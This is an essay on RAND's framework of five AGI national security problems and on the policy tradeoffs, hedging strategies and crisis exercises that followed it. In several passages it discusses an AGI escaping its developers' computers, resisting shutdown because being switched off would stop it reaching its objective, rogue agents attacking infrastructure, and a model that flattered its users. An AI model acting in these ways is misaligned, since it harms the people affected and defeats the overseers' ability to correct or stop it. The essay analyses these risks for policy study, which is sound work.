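# Jim Mitre and Joel Predd on tradeoffs among AGI policy goals and hedging strategy

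## The February 2025 paper and its five problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a nonprofit US policy research organisation, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper on what AGI's arrival could mean for American security. The five problems are wonder weapons (suddenly available capabilities that give their first owner a decisive military advantage), systemic shifts in power between states, nonexperts with the means to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability (a higher risk of conflict while states pursue AGI). Mitre and Predd also argue that progress on one problem can make another worse, so a government should judge its policies against all five.

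### The authors and their question

Mitre heads RAND Global and Emerging Risks. Before RAND, he spent more than a decade in the US Department of Defense, where he worked on scenarios and force planning and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which sets the Pentagon's priorities. Predd, an engineer, has worked at RAND since 2006 and ran its centre for research on military acquisition and technology from 2018 to early 2022, according to a Harvard Berkman Klein Center announcement of a May 2025 talk with the same title as the paper. These careers probably influenced the paper. Defence planners seldom know which war they will have to fight, so they list the contingencies and check a plan against each one, and Mitre and Predd treat AGI in much the same way.

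The paper belongs to RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the initiative launched in December 2023 with a single question: "How should the U.S. government respond to the potential emergence of AGI?" They describe a group of technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers who disagree about timelines and consequences but agree that AI able to replace or exceed human capabilities is technically credible.

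Philanthropic donors fund part of this work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that Mitre and Predd helped edit, lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the donors. All are prominent backers of work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND, which now has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, states that donors have no influence over its findings.

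Mitre and Predd addressed the paper to the US national security community, which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the officials and legislators who direct them. This audience narrows the subject, because from this perspective mass unemployment or the concentration of wealth in a few companies matters only to the extent that it changes a country's power or its risk of war.

### Planning without a forecast

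The paper starts by comparing AI with the atomic bomb. After chemists in Berlin split uranium nuclei at the end of 1938, physicists could see roughly how a bomb might work, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt so. Nobody yet knew whether the engineering would succeed. Mitre and Predd argued that no comparable breakthrough had shown a clear path from AI to a decisive weapon, so nobody could say with confidence what the weapon would be, or whether there would be one.

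They nevertheless thought AGI plausible enough to plan for. When they introduced the initiative's newsletter, they argued that a government which assumes AGI away risks being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". This argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, or even on its being likely. It does assume that the burden of preparing is small compared with the harm of being caught by surprise. That is easy to grant for studies and exercises, but much harder for a crash programme of construction or a military operation against a rival's data centres.

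Mitre and Predd define AGI loosely, without a test that a system must pass or a list of tasks, and they concede that the threshold may be unknowable. This definition suits their approach because planners don't need an exact threshold, since a system that falls short of AGI on some measures might still pose several of the five problems.

The definition also leaves out autonomy, which most of the definitions in the volume by Kreps and colleagues include to some degree. Under Mitre and Predd's definition, a system that only answered questions, but did so brilliantly, would count as AGI. They treat the possibility that AGI might come to act on its own separately, as the fourth problem.

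### The five problems

**Wonder weapons.** The main example comes from nuclear strategy, where a "splendid first strike" destroys so much of the enemy's arsenal that the enemy cannot retaliate, removing the fear that ordinarily deters an attacker. In Senate testimony drawn from the paper and given the same title, Mitre (2025) suggests that an AGI might be so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to retaliate in cyberspace. The owner would then hold a first-mover advantage, the gain from reaching a capability before one's rivals. Mitre expects such an advantage to upset the military balance in important regions, create risks of proliferation and speed up the technological race. SMA (2025), a US defence analysis programme, summarises a talk Mitre gave that June under the paper's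 title. Its summary also mentions tools that could accurately predict how complex situations will turn out, and records that neither kind of wonder weapon existed at the time.

**Systemic shifts in power.** Here the advantage goes to whoever uses AGI best, who may not be whoever builds it first. Mitre relies on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* examined how armed forces adopt new technologies. Mitre concludes from that history that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. If many armed forces gain access to AGI and adopt it at scale, it could change what he calls the building blocks of military competition. One is whether hiders, such as submarines and mobile missile launchers, can evade finders once machines sift all the sensor data. Another is whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of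 cheap ones, and a third is whether headquarters or the unit in the field should make the decisions. Mitre does not predict which side of each contest AGI will favour, but he argues that states which organise themselves to exploit and manage the change could end up with much greater influence.

**Nonexperts and weapons of mass destruction.** An AGI might act as a "malicious mentor". Dangerous information already exists in textbooks and papers, but a beginner may not know which parts matter, what order to take the steps in or why a step failed. An AGI could explain this as a patient expert would, so more people would be able to make a dangerous weapon. Mitre's example is virulent malware. He concedes that someone who knows how to build a weapon of mass destruction still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But he thinks this second barrier is falling too, partly because AI agents,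 which carry out tasks as well as describe them, could do some of the work. The seriousness of the problem depends heavily on the weapon. A system that can write malware has done most of the work of making it, but a pathogen still has to be made in a laboratory.

**Artificial entities with agency.** The fourth problem is that an AGI might have enough autonomy to count as an actor in world affairs, whereas in the first three people use it as an instrument. Mitre asks his audience to imagine an AGI with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box", meaning that it escapes its developers' computers and operates across the internet. Such a system might be misaligned, behaving in ways its designers or operators did not intend, and could do harm that nobody wanted. The extreme case is loss of control, in which the system pursues its own objectives and people can no longer correct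 it or shut it down. Mitre cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony for this. A system needs neither malice nor consciousness to resist being shut down. Whatever its objective, it cannot achieve it once switched off, so a system that plans well enough has a reason to prevent that.

**Instability.** The pursuit of AGI could itself cause a conflict, and rivals' beliefs matter here as much as the technology does. A state that thinks another is close to a first-mover advantage may build up its arms or attack while it still can, even if it is wrong about its rival's progress or intentions. Mitre compares the danger to the miscalculations that people feared in the Cold War. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a splendid first strike reliable against a nuclear power that has deployed its forces well. The attacker could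 never rehearse so complex an operation in real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep critical systems off any network. Fearon is discussing nuclear arsenals, so his argument does not rule out Mitre's purely cyber example, though it does lower the stakes, since a country that had lost its cyberweapons would still have its missiles. In the same volume, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders who fear a rival is about to acquire a disarming strike may attack first even if such a strike is impossible. Instability is therefore the only one of the five problems that could fully develop even if AGI is never built.

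### The testimony of 25 March 2025

A month after publication, Mitre presented the five problems to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The hearing was mainly about how the Pentagon could use AI, and the other two witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, companies that sell AI to governments. Mitre began with a scenario in which, within a few years, a leading AI company announces that its next model can produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of one million programmers as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. He asked what the US government would do.

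In the scenario, a private company makes an announcement and officials have to make a decision, though there is no weapon or enemy. Mitre said the event could seriously disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. He did not say which side would benefit, which seems right, since a million excellent programmers could repair flaws as well as exploit them. Later work at RAND supports the choice of programmers as the example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies the shortage of experts as the main constraint keeping cyber operations from having strategic effects, and expects AI to ease it.

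The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) prints the exchanges that followed in full. Senator Mike Rounds, the chairman, said that the country could not slow down and asked how it should keep the dangers in view. Mitre agreed that the United States should stay at the forefront. He recommended that the government understand the current state of the technology, which private companies are developing, and experiment with military uses, including possible paths to a wonder weapon. He also recommended that it write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or an unexpected Chinese lead.

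Mitre was more reserved about regulation. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked about guardrails, he argued for benchmarks, tests that would show, for instance, whether a new model could help a nonexpert design a lethal and highly transmissible bioweapon. He left it to government to decide what to do about a model that scored badly. He also did not think the Pentagon was ready for that question. He told the senators that its approach lacked any serious attempt to anticipate where AI would be in a few years, and that its contacts with the companies building the most advanced models were ad hoc.

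Mitre closed his statement by proposing the five problems as a rubric for judging how well the National Defense Strategy, which the Department of Defense was about to write, dealt with AGI. A reader could ask whether the strategy prepares for a wonder weapon in a rival's hands, whether it would help the armed forces adopt AGI at scale, whether it does anything about nonexperts or about systems beyond human control, and whether it would calm or alarm other powers. The rubric can help a reader spot omissions, but it doesn't set a standard for a good answer or assign weights to the five problems, so two officials could apply it honestly to the same document and reach opposite verdicts.

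It is easy to leave out some of the five problems. The Washington Times (2025), reporting on the hearing the next day, led with wonder weapons and also covered the balance of power and rogue AI, but omitted nonexperts and instability. A strategy with the same gaps could look thorough to anyone who had not seen all five.

The testimony contains little about how the problems affect one another, beyond the remark that a wonder weapon would add to proliferation and speed up the race. By June, Mitre was giving these effects more weight. According to SMA, he stressed in his talk that progress on one problem could make another worse.

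## The tradeoff argument and the case for hedging

Mitre and Predd's central claim is that a proposal aimed at one of the five problems can ignore another or undermine progress on it. Mitre warned in a June 2025 talk that "progress in addressing one of these problems may undermine others", according to SMA's summary.

Mitre and Predd claim only that these tradeoffs can occur, so some measures may still help with several problems at once. Better protection against the theft of AI models is probably one, since it keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists and preserves any lead the developer has. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in Kreps and colleagues that even rivals may want each other to have this protection, much as the United States and China would each generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be secure. A government should look for measures like this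 first, but they won't settle the largest choices in AI policy, such as how fast to develop AI and who gets access to it.

A policy that makes a problem worse is also more harmful than one that ignores it. A government can add a second policy to deal with nonexperts if the first ignores them, but if the first makes them more dangerous, the second has to undo that damage before it achieves anything. Changing the first policy may then be easier.

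### Racing for a wonder weapon

Suppose the United States launches a crash programme and builds a decisive AI-enabled weapon before China does. In his Senate testimony, Mitre links such a weapon to proliferation and a faster race, and adds that seeking superiority could cause the conflict it was supposed to deter. The other effects described here are inferences from the definitions of the five problems, though several writers have given evidence for them.

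Haste leaves less time for safety work, which makes loss of control more likely. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but in 2025 outside testers were getting between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix more known faults before release, and OpenAI would not have had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. This evidence comes from commercial competition, where a faulty product can be recalled. A military programme might test more carefully, but it would also face less outside scrutiny.

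A crash programme also creates a capability worth stealing. Brundage cites RAND research that found the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. A thief would get the capability without the developer's safeguards, and each further copy would make it more likely to reach a terrorist group. A race between two governments could therefore end up empowering nonexperts.

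A race's effect on systemic shifts in power is less obvious. It draws money and engineers towards inventing the technology, but Mitre expects that adopting it well will matter more. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models while China concentrates on putting models to wide use. If so, the United States could develop AGI first and still lose power relative to China.

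The gain may not last long either. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues against giving up safety regulation to win the race, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That is a good argument against accepting permanent dangers for a temporary lead. It is weaker when the prize is a wonder weapon, because a state that meant to use one immediately might need a lead of only a few weeks. A government could also spend heavily on a race while keeping its safety rules.

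### Speed and the risk of war

Racing to build AGI could frighten a rival into attacking. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper on the United States and China, adding either wonder weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike to the model strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps disputes the assumption that speed is the cause. In her essay in Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret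 a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid some of the misreadings that turn crises into wars.

Brundage thinks the pace of change is itself dangerous. The Cold War became fairly stable only after governments had spent years working out ideas such as mutually assured destruction and setting up ways to talk to each other, but AI could transform the military situation within weeks or months. He also describes a "flash war" in which automated systems react to one another and do serious harm before any human can step in, an analogy to the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

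Even if Kreps is right, her argument gives little support to a race for a wonder weapon. She assumes that governments can see roughly how large their rivals' training runs are and how well their models perform, and a secret weapons programme would hide both. She wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. Her argument also depends on timing. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so moving faster could cut short a long period of ambiguity. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, moving faster would shorten that period by less, and states would have less time to build the transparency that Kreps relies on.

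Measures against instability have side effects too. Karl Mueller's essay in the same volume describes three ways to discourage an attack on AGI facilities: protect or conceal them, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival with transparency or shared technology. Concealment would add to the uncertainty that worries Kreps. Sharing technology would reassure a rival by making it more capable, and the technology could then be stolen from the rival as well.

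### Restricting access or releasing models openly

A government could instead limit the most capable models to users it has vetted. This should make it harder for a nonexpert to find a malicious mentor. People would also have a better chance of shutting down a system that misbehaved, because fewer copies would be running in fewer places. But fewer companies, military units and allies would learn to use the technology, so the country would adopt it more slowly and might lose out in a systemic shift. The few organisations with access would gain power over everyone else. If one of them found a wonder weapon, outsiders would have had little chance to prepare a defence. Foreign governments would be unable to examine the model and might assume the worst.

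Open release, in which a developer lets anyone download and run a model, mostly has the opposite effects. Adoption speeds up, no single owner keeps a monopoly, and rivals can see what the model does. Kreps makes this last point in favour of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which endorsed open models. But nonexperts also gain access and can try to remove the safeguards. If the model turns out to be misaligned, its developer cannot recall the copies.

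A government that is unsure has some reason to start with restriction, since it can loosen a restriction later but cannot reverse a release. This reasoning holds only if officials would in fact loosen it, and the organisations with privileged access would have an interest in persuading them not to.

These links are again inferences from the five definitions, but Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, independently reaches a similar view in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He observes that an intervention against one bad scenario may amplify another, and that the conflict is often between controlling AI and distributing it.

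Barak also explains why the effect on nonexperts depends on the weapon. In cybersecurity, he expects AI eventually to help defenders more than attackers, because it can find bugs, install patches and watch the networks of hospitals and town halls that cannot afford security staff. Wide access to AI would then be part of the defence. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees limiting what models will answer as a way to buy time for better virus detection, vaccines and protective equipment. Mitre's example of a malicious mentor involves malware, where Barak thinks restriction helps least.

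Barak worries most that a small group could use AI to take control of a democracy. The five problems cover this risk poorly because systemic shifts are about power between states. A policy of restricted access might therefore seem to address all five while concentrating power dangerously at home. Barak wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. He also wants the press, the public and the bodies that oversee government to have their own strong models.

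### What the United States and China have in common

The tradeoffs would be milder if the two leading AI powers could agree to slow down or share information. RAND researchers Michael Chase and William Marcellino published a paper on this possibility in August 2025. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a newsletter that introduced the paper, explains that AGI could raise the risk of conflict between the two countries but also give them reasons to cooperate. Chase and Marcellino expect at least some cooperation to leave both sides better off, but they think it will take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" and that this effort should begin immediately.

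The five problems suggest roughly where such an effort might succeed. Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are mainly reasons to compete, because one country's gain in military power or influence is largely the other's loss. Nonexperts and loss of control are reasons to cooperate, because a terrorist's pathogen would threaten both countries and, as Brundage argues, neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. Instability is harder to place. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, but the openness that would reassure a rival might also give away a lead.

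Abraham and colleagues model this mixture of motives as a simple game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Whenever either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. A country facing a cautious rival gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

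If, for example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left-hand side is 2. When c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5, though mutual caution would have given them 6 each. When c is 3, a country facing a cautious rival gets 6 by staying cautious and only 5 by accelerating, so mutual caution can last. But if its rival has already accelerated, the country still does better to follow, getting 3 instead of 1.

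Each government must therefore recognise the danger and also believe that the other recognises it and is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. The result depends on a debatable assumption, which they acknowledge, that the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second reckless programme added to the danger, a government might sometimes do better to hold back even after its rival had sped up.

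Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can provide this verification, because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance by requiring special hardware or watermarks. This might reduce instability, but it would give the cartel's members considerable power over everyone outside it.

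### From tradeoffs to hedging

Mitre and Predd recommend that a government judge its strategy against all five problems and avoid optimising it for one predicted future. These recommendations are separate, because the problems would conflict even if everyone knew exactly how AGI would develop, and the future would be uncertain even if there were only one problem. A government could follow the first and still choose to race, if it concluded that a Chinese wonder weapon would be worse than all the other dangers combined. Following the second would mean not staking everything on a forecast that such a weapon is coming.

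With the tradeoff argument and the case for hedging, Mitre and Predd offer a way to test a strategy but leave its contents largely open. In his written testimony, Mitre asks officials to take AGI seriously and plan for it, but he doesn't prescribe policies. When Senator Rounds questioned him at the hearing, he suggested steps such as experiments and contingency plans, which would be useful in almost any future and commit the country to very little.

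"Hedging" is a reader's description of this approach. It means choosing measures that do acceptably across several possible futures instead of best in one. Predd came close to this idea later in 2025, when he and Matan Chorev urged leaders in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* to prepare for policy tradeoffs and be ready to adapt their plans, whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI. The idea has since appeared in Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which gives priority to avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and in work by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), which advises policymakers to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI.

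### When a hedge pays: an invented example

Suppose a government does not know whether a decisive weapon is achievable. It can race for the weapon, hold back, or hedge by funding a small, well-secured research programme while keeping its safety rules and continuing talks with rivals. The invented payoffs below combine each policy's effects on all five problems into one number, and higher is better. A policy's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the policy's own payoff.

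| Policy | Weapon reachable | Weapon not reachable | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 10 | −10 | 16 |
| Restraint | −10 | 6 | 20 |
| Hedge | 4 | 3 | 6 |

If the government thinks the weapon is reachable with probability p, the expected payoffs are 20p − 10 for racing, 6 − 16p for restraint and 3 + p for the hedge. The hedge has the highest expected payoff when p is between about 0.18 and 0.68, even though it is never the best policy in hindsight. Officials who put p at 0.3 and 0.6 can therefore agree to hedge without settling their argument about the technology. The hedge also has the smallest maximum regret, which may appeal to a government that does not trust any estimate of p.

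These results depend on the 4 in the bottom row, the hedge's payoff when the weapon is reachable. If that payoff were −8, meaning the hedge fails badly, the hedge would not be best at any value of p. Restraint would be better up to a p of about 0.44, and racing would be better above that. The hedge's largest regret would rise to 18, so racing would have the smallest maximum regret. With the other payoffs unchanged, the hedge is the best choice at some value of p only if it yields more than −6.25 when the weapon is reachable.

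The example leaves out a real government's ability to change course as it learns more, which favours a hedge that keeps its options open. It also leaves out rivals' reactions, which may turn a 4 into a −8. An American programme large enough to convince Beijing that a race had begun, but too small to win it, could lead China to speed up and reach the weapon first.

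## From a checklist to plans, July 2025 to late 2026

Officials could use Mitre's rubric to find gaps in a strategy, but it didn't include plans for responding to a crisis. Predd and Matan Chorev addressed that problem in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in July 2025 on the *Foreign Affairs* website and at RAND. They note that the September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes of a steady relationship with Moscow. Chorev and Predd write that policymakers could see many of the forces behind these crises beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. They expect AI to be even more disruptive, and think leaders could face an AI crisis this decade, perhaps within the current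 presidential term.

These examples make a better case for planning in general than for any particular plan. A government that expected terrorism in 2001 could easily have prepared for the wrong attack. Chorev and Predd also predict that some ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will look obvious in hindsight. They are probably right, but that doesn't help an official identify those ideas in advance. RAND runs its exercises partly to find them.

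### The Day After AGI exercises

In a Day After AGI exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours working through an AI crisis, often in the roles of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, trace the format to RAND's older "Day After" games. They doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, because AGI's effects could be very large and are hard to specify. They think policy will more likely develop through particular crises, which officials can rehearse.

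A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss what it means, consider options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a course to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they make a new recommendation. Notetakers record which judgments the advice depended on and which capabilities and playbooks (ready-made plans for a certain kind of crisis) the players wished they had. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours.

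### Two Moonshots

RAND published its first report on the exercises, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in October 2025. It summarises six runs of one scenario. Girven's totals average about 13 players per run, so these six probably had around 80 players. RAND recruits players for the series from policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

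In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The players had to judge the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement before deciding how alarmed to be.

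Much of the debate was about what was holding American companies back. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Sharing classified data would worsen another of the five problems, because a model trained on it would be a more valuable target for the state attackers that worry Brundage.

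The players disagreed most sharply over China. Those who feared falling behind more than they feared a threat to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an entente with Beijing. Players also had to weigh measures that might help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. How seriously they took these measures depended on how valuable they thought a first-mover advantage would be. People who believed in such an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

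Mitre and Predd had described conflicts of this kind eight months earlier. The exercise only modestly confirms their account, because Predd co-wrote both publications and because a scenario that pairs a Chinese crash programme with an American breakthrough was likely to prompt an argument about racing. But it does show that experienced people, given the same briefing, can weigh the dangers so differently that they recommend nearly opposite policies.

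The exercise also exposed a weakness in Mitre and Predd's February paper, which had left the definition of AGI loose. A loose definition is reasonable for planning years ahead, but in Two Moonshots, players' views of how much time the president had to act depended on how they defined AGI. A government that waits until a company announces AGI may have to define it in the middle of the crisis.

Predd and colleagues found more agreement on what the government needed to know. Players wanted it to follow frontier AI at home and abroad, to assess quickly whether AGI gave its owner a durable advantage, and to have a framework for working with the companies. These could help both someone who wants to race and someone who wants a deal with Beijing, so they fit a hedging strategy well. They are also easy to agree on because they postpone the choice between the two.

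### When the culprit is unknown

The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, forces that choice sooner. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators attribute it to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's networks.

Before the players knew who was responsible, they considered how to respond to each possible culprit. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. If the United States wrongly blamed China, it could mobilise against the country it most needed help from.

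Players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Some of these don't fully fit the "no-regret" label. Isolating a data centre, for example, would cut off its users, and officials would regret that if the centre turned out not to be compromised. Hardening infrastructure costs money, but is much more likely to be worth it in any case.

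RAND has looked for such measures in other work too. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six archetypal strategies and end with several no-regret steps. *Planning and Preparedness*, which sets out the research aims of RAND's AGI centre, includes the question of which investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises.

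*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, November 2026) extends the exercises to the economy. It draws on 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly, and the report's main warning is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Unemployment is at most a side issue in the five problems, so a government that planned from the original checklist alone could miss what these players feared most.

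### What role-play can and cannot show

An exercise is a good way to find what a plan has left out. Players who must advise a president within the hour discover that they cannot verify a company's claim, or that no agency has a plan for shutting down infected machines. A single run can reveal such a gap, and officials can then check whether it exists in the real government.

The exercises are much weaker evidence of what leaders would do. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only seven were current or former government principals. One run had a single government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Even former cabinet members would not face the deaths, leaks and political pressure of a real crisis in an exercise. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but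 preparedness", and Smith and colleagues leave judgments about the best policies to later analysis of more runs.

A more serious limit for the tradeoff argument is that no Chinese team can respond to what the players decide, because RAND writes both turns beforehand and the players advise the American president. The exercises can show that American advisers worry about provoking China, but they can't show whether a particular policy would provoke it. Testing that would take a game with an opposing team that chose its own moves, and even then the result would depend on how well that team understood Beijing.

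### Human agency and a stable order

In March 2026, Predd and four co-authors tried to find an aim that the two camps in debates like Two Moonshots could share. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that to realise the benefits of AI, people must be able to live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful agency, which roughly means still directing their own affairs. It argues that humanity also needs a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough to build that way of living.

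The authors call these prerequisites interdependent. Human agency needs stability because governments that expect an attack are unlikely to hold back a useful system while they work out how to control it. Stability presumably needs human agency too, since an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be worth little if neither could control the systems that ran its armed forces.

Yuan (2026) introduced a Chinese translation of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University. The introduction highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity ...". The translation suggests that the argument can be put to a Chinese audience without sounding like a demand for surrender, though it does not show that the Chinese government agrees.

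The shared interest may produce less cooperation than one might expect. A government that expects its rival's AGI to end its self-determination has a strong reason to build AGI first, so two countries could both endorse the principle and cite it as a reason to keep racing. The principle also concerns the self-determination of states, so a government might preserve its own freedom of action while its citizens lost theirs, which is close to what worries Barak. The two prerequisites do add a description of success that the checklist lacked, though some outside critics want a more definite goal.

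### AGI Rideout

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller published the AGI Rideout strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack can still retaliate, so an enemy gains little by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage, would itself endanger the United States. They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They want the country to avoid disaster and keep as many long-term options as it can.

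The strategy helps most with instability. If American data centres and their supplies of power and chips could survive an attack, a rival would have less reason to attack them. A president who expected the country to withstand a Chinese breakthrough would also feel less pressure to react rashly to news of one. But the rival must know about this resilience and believe it is real. It is harder to make countermeasures reassuring, because a programme for disabling China's AI-enabled weapons could look to Beijing like preparation for a first strike.

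Rideout also offers a sensible answer to wonder weapons. A good defence reduces what the first owner gains, and the United States could develop one without reaching every breakthrough first. However, although engineers can prepare general defences in advance, such as secure networks and spare communications, they cannot finish a specific countermeasure until they know what the weapon is. If a rival could use the weapon decisively within weeks, the countermeasure might come too late.

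Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. This would help indirectly with systemic shifts in power by leaving the country free to adopt AGI widely. But Mitre expects the largest gains to go to states that reorganise themselves around the technology. A country could protect its AI industry very well and still have armed forces that used AGI poorly.

The strategy does least to address the threat from nonexperts. Protecting a data centre from missiles does nothing to stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen, and most defences against a rival's armed forces are unsuited to that threat. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) propose capabilities that might supplement the strategy, including proliferation monitoring, better biological surveillance and early warning, and stronger intelligence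 and counterintelligence.

Loss of control also gets little coverage, and resilience could do harm here. Backup power and water systems would help a country survive an attack by rogue AI agents, as the Robot Insurgency players recognised. But spreading copies of a model across protected sites, so that no enemy could destroy them all, would make the model harder to shut down if it were misaligned. Frelinger and Mueller also refuse to restrict the pace of progress, which leaves safety researchers with no extra time. A government that adopted Rideout would need separate policies for controlling its own systems and a reliable off switch built into the infrastructure it was protecting.

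### Early access and forced withdrawal in 2026

In June 2026, the US government began to make choices like those in the exercises. Some of its measures resemble what the players had asked for, but the resemblance is not evidence that RAND's work caused them.

On 2 June, President Trump signed a revised executive order on advanced AI. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the order, according to another law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to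 30 days before trusted partners receive the model, and to work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

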